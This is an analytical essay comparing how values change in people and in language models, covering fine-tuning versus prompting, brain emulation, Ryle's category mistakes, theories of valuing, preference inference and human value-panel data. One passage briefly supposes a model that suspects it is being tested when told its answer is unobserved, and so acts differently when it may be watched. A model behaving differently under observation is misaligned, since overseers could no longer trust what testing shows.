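# Is It a Category Mistake to Compare Value Change in Humans and Language Models?

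## The claim that models' values change easily and people's do not

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build chat assistants from these models, and both the companies and their critics describe the assistants in psychological terms, saying that a model is honest or cautious, or that it cares about the person it is talking to. A value, as the term is used here, is a lasting priority that guides choices across many situations. People have values in this sense, or at least psychologists study them as if they do. Many writers on artificial intelligence say that models have something similar, and that it is far easier to change than people's values.

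In its strongest form, the claim is that a developer who dislikes how a model weighs caution against boldness can collect examples of the preferred behaviour, train the model on them for a few hours, and have a model with different priorities the same day. Parents, teachers, preachers and therapists work on people for years, and the priorities they are trying to change shift slowly if at all. The developer also chooses every sentence the model trains on and what counts as success, whereas a school has a child for only a few hours a day and cannot control what the child's brain finds rewarding. If a training run goes badly, the developer can reload the previous day's copy and try again. On this view, a model keeps its values only as long as whoever controls the training wants it to, while a person's values survive most attempts by other people to change them.

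The claim may be comparing the steadiest thing about people with the least steady thing about models. People sell what their employer pays them to sell, and they behave differently at work, at home and in a crowd. Models also give different answers to different prompts without any retraining. Whether the comparison is uneven depends on what exactly happens when a developer "changes" a model.

### Training, fine-tuning and prompting

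A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic in which billions of adjustable numbers, the weights, determine how an input turns into an output. The input is text cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The output is a probability for every token that might come next. During the first and longest phase of training, a program feeds the network an enormous amount of human writing and keeps nudging the weights in whatever direction would have made the actual next token more probable. Write θ for the weights and x₁, …, x_T for the tokens of a passage. Training then lowers the quantity

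L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

by repeating the step θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) is the direction in which L rises fastest and η is a small step size. Nothing in the formula refers to values. Whatever the network picks up about honesty or greed, it picks up because honest and greedy people wrote the text, and predicting what such people write next takes some grasp of how they go on.

A network at this stage will continue almost any text in almost any voice. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on chosen examples. It changes the weights in the same kind of small steps, usually with far less data. Developers use it to make an assistant, either by training on sample conversations in which the assistant is helpful and polite, or by scoring the model's own answers and adjusting the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The resulting character, including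 its manners and apparent concerns, is a persona. The default assistant is one persona among many, since the same weights will also produce a pirate or a surly clerk on request.

Once the model is in use, its weights ordinarily stay fixed. Anything specific to a conversation reaches the model through the context, which is all the text it receives before it answers. This includes the user's question, the earlier turns of the conversation, and usually a system prompt, which contains instructions that the company running the service puts at the top. If the company edits the system prompt, the model's next answer can differ, but the old behaviour returns when the company undoes the edit, because the weights haven't changed.

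A model with weights θ gives an answer y with probability p_θ(y | c), where c is the context. Prompting changes c, and fine-tuning changes θ. With θ fixed, the model is a context-conditioned policy, which is a rule that maps each situation or prompt to a behaviour. Calling it a policy implies nothing about what lies behind the behaviour, and rival accounts of valuing disagree about whether such a rule could ever amount to having a value. When two people say that somebody "changed the model's values", one may mean an edit to c and the other an edit to θ, which are very different events.

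### Brain emulation, and why the claim matters

The claim matters a good deal to an argument about brain emulations, which do not exist yet. A brain emulation would be a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) divides the task into recording the activity of living neurons, mapping the wiring, and building a working model that fits both. The mapping destroys the brain, because technicians preserve it chemically after death, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each one. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams for adult fruit flies, but nobody has yet recorded every spike from more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, so a human emulation is a long way off.

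Zanichelli and colleagues use "emulation" only for a model that matches the original's outputs by reproducing their internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. They call a model that matches only the outputs a "simulation", and their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could copy the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. But a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, so if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model would most likely produce an invented answer. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

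The memory example becomes the case for emulation if the memory is replaced with a value. A model trained on text has absorbed how people talk about loyalty, whereas an emulation of a loyal person would contain whatever makes that person loyal. Proponents hope the emulation would therefore stay loyal even in a situation nobody had ever written about. The forum essay *Alignment as uploading with more steps* also treats a sped-up copy of a person as proof that a more capable agent can share the aims of a less capable one. The essay nonetheless predicts that a copy made once will drift from the original unless deliberate steps are taken to prevent it. Emulation also raises the question of whose values the copy would carry. *3. Uploading*, part of a series on AI and ethics, argues that uploaded people would not be aligned with humanity, or even with one another, since people are not aligned with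 one another now.

Carrying human values securely thus involves both getting suitable values into a system and keeping them there. The diary example is about the first, and the claim that people's values resist change is about the second. If that resistance is real and a copy inherits it, an emulation is the safer way to carry the values. Both conditions are open to doubt. An emulation would be a file on a computer, and whoever held the file could alter its mechanism directly, which outsiders mostly can't do to a living brain.

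The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, written with the model Claude Opus 4.6, finds the safety case for emulation weak for other reasons. It questions whether an emulated human would be more trustworthy than an AI system. Researchers can see much more of what goes on inside a language model, and by the time emulations exist they will have spent far more effort designing and testing such models. It is also not obvious that people are very trustworthy, especially in circumstances as strange as those an emulation would wake up in. An emulation might not reproduce the person faithfully, either. The most advanced whole-animal model the memo identifies, of a roundworm, reproduces basic movement, but its synapses are fixed and it cannot learn. To last more than seconds or minutes, an emulation of a person would need the rules by which experience changes a brain,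 which neuroscientists understand poorly. According to the memo, getting these rules slightly wrong would probably produce a recognisable person with altered learning, emotional control and personality, rather like someone after long exposure to a drug.

That last point deserves more weight in this dispute than it usually gets, because it describes a change of character that nobody intended and that no amount of firmness in the original person would prevent. Some proposals would add a larger disturbance. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* considers a successful emulation that raises its own intelligence by modifying itself, and argues that such a large intervention is a poor way to keep a personality intact. The memo relies on argument and rough estimates, though, and reports no experiment on anyone's values. Its point about visibility also raises a problem, since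 the access that lets researchers inspect a network also lets them, or a thief, rewrite it. The memo observes that language models already encode a rich model of human values, but a defender of emulation can reply that a skilled con man also understands those values without holding them.

### Ryle's category mistake

A comparison can fail because the data are poor, or because the two things compared don't belong on one scale. In *Descartes' myth*, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) gave the second kind of confusion its standard name, a category mistake, which means treating something of one logical type as if it belonged to another. He imagines a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields and offices, and then asks where the University is. The visitor has taken the University for one more building or institution, when it is the way all of them are organised.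 Ryle also gives the example of John Doe, who will find the Average Taxpayer strangely elusive if he thinks of him as a fellow citizen, because Doe can be a friend, an enemy or a stranger to Richard Roe but not to the Average Taxpayer.

Ryle's main target was the idea that the mind is a second, ghostly thing housed in the body, but one of the tests he applies to it is useful well beyond that argument. Terms of the same category can be listed together. A shopper can buy a left-hand glove and a right-hand glove, but the pair is not a third item. When a developer announces that a model has new weights, new answers and new values, Ryle's test raises two possibilities without deciding between them. The developer might be counting like a shopper who lists the pair as a third item, or the values might be a further fact about the model that the weights and the answers each reveal only in part.

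Comparing people with models does not seem to be a category mistake in the strict sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* gives "The number two is blue" as a typical example, a sentence that is odd in a way that a plain falsehood is not. "The model's values changed on Tuesday" is not odd in that way, and engineers say such things and are understood by other engineers. The entry concedes, however, that category mistakes are hard to define and that the link between such sentences and Ryle's argument about minds is not entirely clear.

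A less famous idea of Ryle's fits the case better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* explains that he thought most expressions change their logical force from one context to the next while their senses stay closely related, and that people who overlook this get into philosophical trouble. What changes is what follows from a statement and what would count as evidence for it. If a friend says that Anna values honesty, it follows that Anna will probably tell the truth next year about matters that have not come up yet, even to her own disadvantage. An engineer who says that a model values honesty may mean only that it did well on a set of test prompts last week. Each remark is fine by itself, but someone who combines them to say that the model's values change faster than Anna's may be comparing two different things.

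Better measurement cannot fix a category mistake, such as asking what colour the number two is. But if the comparison only judges people and models on different terms, researchers can fix it by using the same terms for both and measuring again.

### Where the comparison could slip

The claim that models' values change easily and people's do not may compare different kinds of things. A person has one body and one continuous history. "The model" can mean a file of weights, the persona those weights present by default, or a single ten-minute conversation, and one file can run many conversations at once. When someone says that retraining changed the model's values, the file is what changed. Comparing that file with one person is only one option. A person could instead be compared with the persona, and the file with something larger than a person, such as a culture that produces many different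 characters.

Even when the claim compares the right things, it may compare different kinds of change. A model may praise thrift under one prompt and spending under another, just as a man may say one thing about money to his grandmother and another on a date. Nobody would conclude from this that the man's values had changed. The human half of the claim is based on what lasts in people through changes of company and mood. If the model half is based on what a particular reply contained, the claim compares a lasting priority with a momentary answer, which we would expect to change more easily. Fine-tuning, however, might change something that shows up across many unrelated situations, and that would be much more comparable to a change of values in a person.

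The interventions may differ as well, and the phrase "in hours" obscures this mismatch more than the others. Persuasion, schooling and therapy all reach the brain through the senses, and their effect depends on how the brain processes them. Fine-tuning calculates how to adjust each trainable weight to make the desired answer more likely, then makes those adjustments. Nobody can do that to a person's synapses. A closer equivalent of persuasion would be an argument typed into a prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged.

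But people do not divide neatly into a fixed part and a prompted part either. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* notes that an artificial network's training and use are separate stages, while a brain's are not. Neurons respond within milliseconds, synapses strengthen and weaken over minutes and hours, and the wiring itself grows and thins over days and weeks. A long talk with a friend therefore both prompts a person and trains them a little. Elapsed time is also a poor measure of how much training has taken place, since a fine-tuning run of a few hours can put more text through a network than a person reads in a year.

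### One recommendation, three causes

Suppose a shop sells two vacuum cleaners of about equal quality, the Arden and the Bell. An employee has always recommended whichever suits the customer's floors. Then the makers of the Arden start paying her a bonus for each one she sells, and within a week she recommends it to nearly everybody.

The shop's website has a chat assistant built on a language model. It, too, used to ask about floors. The manager adds a line to its system prompt telling it to recommend the Arden, and it does so from the next reply onwards.

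A rival shop uses the same model. Its developer leaves the system prompt unchanged and instead fine-tunes the model on several hundred conversations in which the assistant steers the customer to the Arden. This assistant also recommends the Arden. Someone reading the three transcripts might not be able to tell which came from whom.

Which of them has changed its values?

The fine-tuned model seems the most likely to have changed its values, because it will keep recommending the Arden without a bonus or an instruction. But it may have acquired little more than a habit of producing a brand name, and may still warn customers as readily as before that the Arden clogs on thick carpet. The model with the extra line in its prompt will go back to asking about floors as soon as the manager deletes the line. One could say that its values changed and then changed back, or that its single priority was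 always to do what the shop asks and only the request was new. The same may be true of the employee, if she always cared about money and the bonus gave her a new way to earn it. Or, after a year of bonuses, she may have talked herself into believing that the Arden is the better machine, and may keep recommending it long after the bonuses stop.

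## Philosophical and formal arguments on what separates a value from a behaviour

The shop employee who still recommends the Arden after a year of bonuses may have come to value something new, or she may want what she always wanted. Philosophers and economists have proposed several ways to tell these cases apart. These don't all lead to the same conclusion about her, and their conclusions differ even more on whether the fine-tuned assistant has values that could change at all.

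### Wanting something and thinking it worth wanting

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, separates desiring from valuing with the case of a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees no worth in the injury, not even a small worth that other considerations outweigh, but he wants to inflict it in spite of himself. For Watson, the source of a want matters because the same want can have several sources. A person may want to eat out of hunger, for the sake of health, or because meals are pleasant.

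Watson describes two systems in a person. The valuational system is the set of considerations that, together with factual beliefs, produces the person's judgements about what to do, all things considered. The motivational system is whatever moves the person to act. The two overlap a good deal, because we would not believe that someone held a value if it never inclined them to act, but a person can still be moved to do something other than what they judge best. Watson suggests that someone's values are roughly the principles and ends they would describe, when calm and not deceiving themselves, as making up a good and defensible life.

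On this account, the employee's values have changed only if her considered judgements have. If she pushes the Arden all day but thinks after work that she ought to be asking about floors, the bonus has changed her motivation but not her values. If she would sincerely defend the Arden when calm and away from work, her values may have shifted. Watson adds the complication that some desires affect judgement temporarily, so that a person calls something good only while craving it.

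A chat assistant easily meets part of Watson's description, since it can produce all-things-considered judgements and defend them at length. The requirement that these judgements be made in a cool moment is harder to meet. A system prompt that praises the Arden may produce a reasoned defence of the Arden that vanishes when the manager deletes the prompt, which looks more like a judgement coloured by a craving than like a new value. There is also no obviously neutral condition to return the model to, since an empty system prompt is also a context. The fine-tuned assistant comes closer to meeting this requirement if it defends the Arden under many unrelated prompts and its recommendations follow the principles it states even when nobody has asked about them.

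In *Dispositional theories of value*, David Lewis (1999) proposes that something of the right category is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He then has to specify what attitude valuing is, which things belong to the category, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and what kind of necessity the equivalence has. His answer to the first question is that valuing is desiring to desire, a definition that Jahn and Beck (2023) quote in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*. On this view, a smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes desires smoking without valuing it.

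Lewis's definition distinguishes a change in what someone values from a change in what is in fact a value, and the phrase "changed its values" could mean either. What the employee values changes if she comes to want to be a person who wants to sell Ardens. What is in fact a value depends on what we would value under ideal conditions, so it does not change merely because one employee on commission starts to value something else. Retraining a model could at most change what the model values, and only if the model has desires about its own desires. Its answers to questions about what it would like to want are some evidence that it does, but it might give those answers without having such desires, because it learned to talk from people who have them and often write about them.

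Watson objects to this family of views, and specifically to Harry Frankfurt's claim that people identify with some of their desires by having higher-order desires about them. Watson replies that higher-order desires are still desires, so adding them to a conflict only adds more competing desires, and a person may not care which of them wins. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* raises a similar objection to Watson's own account, arguing that he gives no reason to think people evaluate themselves correctly and so moves the regress from desires to values without stopping it. If nobody can say what makes a value a person's own, it is unfair to fault models for lacking it.

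A plainer distinction, between recognising a norm and embracing it, may be more useful for models. In the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), Michael Smith considers the rule of etiquette that a letter written in the third person should get a reply in the third person. Someone can recognise this rule and apply it correctly to every letter without caring about it. Embracing the rule means, very roughly, wanting to answer letters that way. A good score on a test of moral knowledge therefore doesn't show that a model embraces the norms it recognises, just as it wouldn't for a job candidate.

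### A cluster of attitudes, or a state behind them

Samuel Scheffler thinks that accounts of valuing that rely on a single judgement or desire leave too much out. As Jahn and Beck explain, he holds that valuing something involves at least four elements: the person believes the thing is good or worthy, is susceptible to a range of emotions about it, tends to experience those emotions as appropriate, and treats considerations about it as reasons when deciding what to do. For example, someone who values a friendship worries when the friend is ill, thinks the worry is appropriate, and counts the illness as a reason to cancel a holiday.

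A change of value is then a change in the cluster, which can happen piecemeal. Suppose the employee once felt bad when an Arden clogged on a customer's carpet. If she still feels bad and still thinks she should, but sells the Arden anyway, her sales have changed completely while most of the old cluster remains. A model can probably meet the fourth element in a behavioural sense, because it can consider a customer's carpets in its reasoning and change its advice accordingly. A sceptic will object that a model lacks the two emotional elements. Whether it does depends on whether an emotion requires feeling or only the right pattern of causes and effects. Scheffler says that valuing "involves" these elements, which leaves open whether they make up valuing or usually accompany it.

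Jahn and Beck think this ambiguity is found throughout the literature. They distinguish two accounts of valuing. On the surface account, valuing something is having enough of the characteristic dispositions to act, feel and deliberate. On the layer account, it is a mental state that represents the thing as valuable and normally causes those dispositions. Their example is Barak, who has been an attentive partner to Abby for years when he becomes severely depressed. He stops noticing her needs and no longer responds to her good or bad news, but when asked, he sincerely says that he values the relationship. On the surface account he has stopped valuing it, while on the layer account he may well still value it, and his sincere answer is evidence that the underlying state is intact.

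The choice between these accounts can determine the result of the comparison before anyone collects data. Most of us are inclined to say that Barak's values are still in there somewhere. If a model no longer acted in any way as if it cared about honesty after a fine-tuning run, few engineers would say that the value was still in there, even if the model still output statements that honesty mattered to it. Someone who applies the layer account to Barak and the surface account to the model will conclude that human values are sturdier because they switched definitions.

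Jahn and Beck suggest that the dispute depends largely on what we want the concept of a value for, and they endorse neither account. The surface account suits people who need to know how somebody will act when it matters, and it rules out the excuse that someone who acts unkindly is kind deep down. The layer account offers deeper explanations but requires stronger claims about what is in the head. Either account is defensible, provided we apply the same one to both humans and language models.

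### Explaining a new choice without a new value

Economists have a reason to be suspicious of explanations that appeal to changed values, because any surprising behaviour can be put down to a change of taste after the fact. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed that researchers should treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and look for changes in prices and constraints instead. For example, a person who listens to a lot of music usually comes to enjoy it more. Stigler and Becker said that past listening builds up a skill, so an hour of music yields more appreciation. In their broad sense of "price", this lowers the price of appreciation, so the person consumes more of it even though their underlying taste hasn't changed.

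The employee's first week of bonuses fits this perfectly, since the pay for one of her options went up. The prompted assistant fits almost as well if we assume that its steady priority is doing what the shop asks. The fine-tuned assistant is harder to fit, because nobody changed its instructions or its rewards at the moment of sale. A determined follower of Stigler and Becker could say that training made it better at selling Ardens, but if that is allowed, nothing done to a person or a model will ever count as a change of value. Stigler and Becker conceded that their thesis can't be proved directly. It is more useful as a reminder to check the prices first than as a finding that human values are fixed.

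Franz Dietrich and Christian List's *Reason-Based Choice and Context-Dependence* (2016) allows more variation in what motivates an agent. In its model, an agent ranks options by their properties, and only some properties motivate the agent in a given context. Context can affect choices in two ways. It can change an option's properties. For example, taking an apple from a full bowl is fine, but taking the last one is rude, so a polite guest who likes apples leaves it. The guest has the same concerns in both cases. Context can also change which properties motivate the agent, as when a guest who normally thinks about manners stops thinking about them after four drinks.

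The line in the shop assistant's system prompt could work in either way. It may give the Arden a new property, being what the shop has asked for, which the model weighs against the customer's floors. Or it may stop the model from taking the floors into account. The recommendation is the same in both cases, but the model might warn a customer with thick carpet in the first case and not in the second.

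### An agent that picks X in private and Y in public

An invented example shows what it takes to separate these explanations. Suppose an agent, either a person or a model, picks X in private and Y in public. It may have a single scale of value on which X is worth 3 and Y is worth 2, plus 2 for reputation when it chooses Y in public. X then wins by 3 to 2 in private, and Y wins by 4 to 3 in public. Alternatively, it may have two context-bound values, one favouring X when it is alone and one favouring Y when it has an audience.

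We can distinguish the two explanations by observing a public choice with no reputation at stake. Ordinary private and public choices won't distinguish them, however many we observe, because both explanations fit all of those choices.

| Situation | Worth of X on the single scale | Worth of Y on the single scale | Choice with one scale | Choice with two context-bound values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
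| Private | 3 | 2 | X | X |
| Public, reputation at stake | 3 | 2 + 2 = 4 | Y | Y |
| Public, no reputation at stake | 3 | 2 | X | Y |

The single scale also implies a threshold. If reputation is worth r, the agent picks Y in public only when 2 + r is more than 3, so an experimenter who gradually lowers the stakes should see the agent switch to X as r falls below 1. An agent with two context-bound values has no reason to switch at any particular point. On the single scale, behaviour can also change while the worth of X and Y stays the same, as when r drops from 2 to 0.5 and the agent's public choice reverses. If the worth of X drops from 3 to 1, the agent starts picking Y in private too, and that is a change of value in a much fuller sense.

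The test works only if the agent believes that its reputation is safe. A person who has spent years under observation may not believe it, and a model told that nobody will read its answer may take that statement as a sign that it is being tested. A choice of Y in the third row would refute the reputation explanation, but someone who wants to keep a single scale could fit the data again by replacing the reputation bonus with a bonus for conforming in company, whatever the consequences. In Dietrich and List's terms, this gives Y a new property and leaves the agent's concerns unchanged.

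### Why a complete record of behaviour is not enough

Both explanations of the private and public choices assume that the agent picks whatever it ranks highest, which people often don't do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we can infer about an agent's preferences from its behaviour when we don't know how rational it is either.

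They describe the agent with three objects. A policy, π, gives the agent's action in every situation. A reward function, R, gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1, for how much the agent wants it. A planner, p, takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all the agent's good sense and also its biases and blunders. An explanation of the agent is a planner and a reward function that together produce the observed policy:

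p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the agent's whole policy π, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, so watching the agent for longer cannot help.

Their first result is that every reward function can fit the behaviour exactly, given the right planner. For any R, if the planner p ignores its input and always returns π, then p(R) = π. The employee might love money, hate it, or care only about the colour of the boxes, and a suitably odd planner would still produce the same behaviour.

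The obvious response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and they show that three absurd explanations come out close to the shortest possible:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner just returns π.
- The agent wants to do exactly what it does. Its reward is 1 for the action it takes and 0 for any other, and it greedily takes the higher number.
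- The agent wants the reverse of everything it does, and its planner picks the worst option every time.

Each of these needs little more than a description of π. Any correct explanation is enough to compute π in one short step, so none can be much simpler than π.

The other half of the argument is a change of sign. Suppose somebody has found the sensible explanation, with planner p and reward R. Define −p as the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its negative. Then

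(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The reversed explanation predicts the same action in every situation, and its two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a program. So we cannot use simplicity to distinguish an agent that competently pursues what it likes from one that incompetently pursues the opposite. In the private and public example, the reversed agent has a scale on which X is worth −3 and Y is worth −2, a penalty of 2 for choosing Y in public with reputation at stake, and a habit of choosing the lowest total. It makes the same choices as the single-scale agent in all three rows of the table.

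Armstrong and Mindermann also make a weaker argument, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include facts like that. But they present this argument as a conjecture with qualitative support, and it depends on measuring simplicity in a "reasonable" programming language, since one could design a language that gives the sensible explanation a one-character name. The sign change requires only a language that can express minus signs briefly.

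We work out what other people want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and how they tend to go wrong, and that we did not get these from observation alone. Their proof does not depend on anything about brains, so it applies to a model's context-conditioned policy as much as to a person's. In both cases, behaviour alone does not determine what is valued. We have had a lifetime's practice with the assumptions that suit people, but it is not clear that the same ones suit a network.

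The same difficulty arises when somebody interferes with the agent. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a person whose behaviour an outside agent can override, by means ranging from manipulative advertising to coercive brain surgery. The person may now be rationally pursuing a new reward, or the outsider may have forced them to act against an unchanged one. Both explanations fit the behaviour before and after the interference. Likewise, the rival shop's assistant may now want Ardens sold, or its conduct may have been overridden. Armstrong and Mindermann propose to detect an override by how badly the new behaviour serves the original reward, but an observer must first decide what the original reward was.

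A second appendix suggests looking beyond behaviour to the procedure that produces it. In its example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand, Bob has been betting with great confidence, and she calls. She may want the money and be estimating her chances from the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and be judging from his confidence that he will. Her action and the evidence in front of her are the same in both cases. Someone who could read the procedure she followed could see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, and whether it led her to call when her chances were good or when they were poor. But that reader would need to know that a given quantity in the procedure really represents her chance of winning, and neither neurons nor network weights come with labels.

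### Whether models have "only" a policy

On the surface account, a person's values are also a context-conditioned policy. A disposition means that if a certain condition holds, the agent will probably act, feel or deliberate in a certain way, and enough dispositions together form such a policy. Anna's honesty is a broad one, since it covers tax forms as well as compliments. The surface account therefore doesn't support rejecting the comparison on the grounds that people have values and models have only a context-conditioned policy.

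The best reply is that people also endorse, remember and defend their values. Endorsement is Watson's point, but a model's endorsements count for little if they change with the prompt. Memory is a clearer difference. Anna remembers refusing to lie for a colleague last year and would be ashamed to tell the same lie now, so her past conduct gives her an additional reason not to. A model with fixed weights does not remember yesterday's conversation unless someone puts a record of it in the context. Still, this is a difference in what sustains a value, not in whether someone has it, since a person who can no longer form new memories may still be kind.

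The ability to defend one's values does not cleanly separate humans from language models, since a model can argue with a user who wants it to lie, and people can do very little against the effects of a drug or a brain injury.

Endorsing, remembering and defending are also things that agents do under certain conditions, so a surface theorist can add them to the dispositions that make up the policy. The reply distinguishes Anna from the network only if her endorsements express a state that produces the rest of her conduct and the network has no such state. This may be true, but calling the network a policy does not show it, just as a transcript of Anna's conversations would not show that she has such a state.

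Watson also says that a person can reject some of her values only from the standpoint of others that she keeps. He is inclined to think that when the split is severe enough, having more than one standpoint amounts to having none. This applies more strongly to models than to most people, because the same weights can produce a miser in one conversation and a spendthrift in the next, with equal conviction and no sign of conflict. By Watson's standard, the weights would then value neither thrift nor spending, and any values would belong to the miser and the spendthrift.

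## Questionnaires repeated over years in people and over prompts in models

Argument alone won't settle whether the miser and the spendthrift have values. Psychologists study whether people's values change by giving them the same questionnaire again years later. Other researchers have since given these questionnaires to language models and compared the results with the human ones. Models look much less stable than people in this comparison. On one standard measure, a change of text format moved ChatGPT's scores eleven times as far as eight years of early adulthood moved people's. How to interpret this result depends on what the measure divides by.

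### Schwartz's ten values

The questionnaires come from the work of psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who proposed in 1992 that people everywhere recognise the same ten basic values but rank them differently. He arranged the ten in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Researchers often merge them into four groups.

| Group | Value | What a person high on it cares about |
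|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently |
| | Stimulation | Novelty, excitement and challenge |
| | Hedonism | Pleasure and enjoying life |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by the standards of their society |
| | Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability |
| | Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social rules |
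| | Tradition | The customs of their culture or religion |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people close to them |
| | Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature |

Self-transcendence lies opposite self-enhancement, and conservation lies opposite openness to change. Someone who wants power over others will often have to act against everyone's welfare to get it, so few people should rank both power and universalism near the top.

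*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) describes the two main questionnaires. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate 57 value terms from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The Portrait Values Questionnaire is less abstract. It describes imaginary people, such as a woman who wants to be very successful and hopes others will notice, and respondents mark on a six-point scale how much each one is like them. A person's score for a value is the average of their answers to the items that measure it.

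Many researchers then subtract the person's average across all the items. Suppose Anna gives security a 5 and averages 4 overall, while Ben gives everything a 6. Ben's raw score for security is higher, but after the subtraction Anna has +1 and Ben has 0, because only Anna rated security above some of the other items.

### How to calculate stability

Mean-level change is the average score on a value on the second occasion, M₂, minus the average on the first, M₁. Cohen's d expresses this change in standard deviations. For two groups of equal size,

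d = (M₂ − M₁) / s, where s = √[(s₁² + s₂²) / 2]

and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the scores on the two occasions. In a study of people, d therefore compares how far the average moved with how much people differ from one another.

The other two measures are correlations. Write x(i, v, t) for person i's score on value v at time t.

Rank-order stability of value v = correlation, across people i, of x(i, v, 1) with x(i, v, 2)

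Ipsative stability of person i = correlation, across values v, of x(i, v, 1) with x(i, v, 2)

If Anna values tradition more than Ben does at both 30 and 42, that raises the rank-order stability of tradition. If she values tradition more than pleasure at both ages, that raises her ipsative stability, which researchers usually average over everyone in the sample.

The measures can give different results. If half a town comes to value benevolence one point more and the other half one point less, d is 0 even though everyone has changed, and only the correlations show the change. If everyone's benevolence rises by one point, its rank-order stability is 1, however large d is.

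Studies with many rounds also report an intraclass correlation, which is the variance between people divided by the total variance. A value of 0.5 means that half the variation in scores comes from differences between people, and half from differences in each person's answers from year to year.

### What the human panels found

Smallenbroek and colleagues analysed two German panels. One consisted of 242 peace activists and sympathisers, most of them highly educated. They answered ten items every three and a half years from 1999, when they were about 28, until 2017. The other panel consisted of 7,833 people from a representative survey of the general population, with eight rounds between 1990 and 2016. That survey used older questions, which the researchers matched to Schwartz's four groups, and only 22 per cent of its respondents gave answers spanning the whole period.

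Both Dutch studies drew on the same national panel. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) kept only the 1,599 people who had answered in all seven rounds over 12 years, and who were aged 16 to 84 at the start. In *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024) worried that people who stay that long are unusual, so they included everyone aged 25 to 70 who had answered the value questions at least once in an 11-year period. This gave them 10,860 people, observed about three times each.

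| Study | People | Rank-order stability | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallenbroek and colleagues, activists | 242 | 0.48 to 0.69 over 3.5 years | 0.55 to 0.58 |
| Smallenbroek and colleagues, general population | 7,833 | 0.32 to 0.72 over 2 to 9 years | 0.45 to 0.50 |
| Leijen and colleagues | 1,599 | 0.53 on average over 1 to 3 years, 0.44 over 12 years | – |
| Smallenbroek and Stanciu | 10,860 | – | 0.45 to 0.59 |

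The intraclass correlations are fairly precise, with 95 per cent intervals running from 0.49 to 0.63 across the activists' four value groups and from 0.44 to 0.60 across the seven values in the larger Dutch study. Leijen and colleagues also found an average ipsative stability of 0.61 over the 12 years. Individuals varied widely. A quarter of the respondents scored below 0.47, and one person's priorities almost exactly reversed, with a correlation of −0.97.

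Smallenbroek and Stanciu describe the variation in their data as almost equally divided between differences among people and change within them. This is compatible with the claim that people's values barely move, because the change within people also includes the effects of misread questions and bad moods. Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite earlier work in which answers given six weeks apart correlated at only 0.75, though hardly anyone overhauls their priorities in that time. When they allowed for a steady trend in each person's values, those trends explained only 1 to 2 per cent of the variation.

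We can roughly correct Leijen and colleagues' figures for noise. If noise multiplies every correlation by the same factor, dividing the 12-year correlation by the one between neighbouring rounds cancels that factor and gives 0.44 / 0.53 = 0.83. So if no real change happened between neighbouring rounds, people's underlying order would correlate at about 0.83 after 12 years. Some real change probably did happen, which would make the true figure lower. But most of the drop from 1 to 0.44 appears within a year or two, which looks more like noise than a slow change in what people care about.

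Values do drift somewhat, though. The activists' average for conservation values rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a nine-point scale over 18 years, or about 0.4 of the initial standard deviation. In the larger Dutch study, universalism rose by 0.021 standard deviations a year, which would add up to 0.23 over 11 years. Younger people's values change more, with average ipsative stability of 0.48 among the millennials in Leijen and colleagues' sample and 0.64 among the baby boomers.

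Even large upheavals seem to change people's values less than one might expect. Schuster, Pinkowski and Fischer (2019), in *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, reviewed 19 publications covering 25 adult samples. They found moderate to high rank-order stability, even through potentially life-changing transitions, and small changes that rarely went the way theory predicted. They cite a study by Lönnqvist, Leikas and Verkasalo in which new mothers moved towards conservation values, a study of migrants before and after their move, and a later paper by the same group on a "rebound effect" in values.

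Swedish soldiers answered a questionnaire before and after six months at war in Afghanistan. Their average rank-order stability was 0.82 and their average ipsative stability 0.75, according to *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues, 2023), which collected human results to compare with a model's. The soldiers' 0.82 is higher than the 0.75 found in other people over six weeks without a war. Differences between questionnaires and samples can evidently matter as much as what happened to the people in between, so small gaps between any of these numbers mean little.

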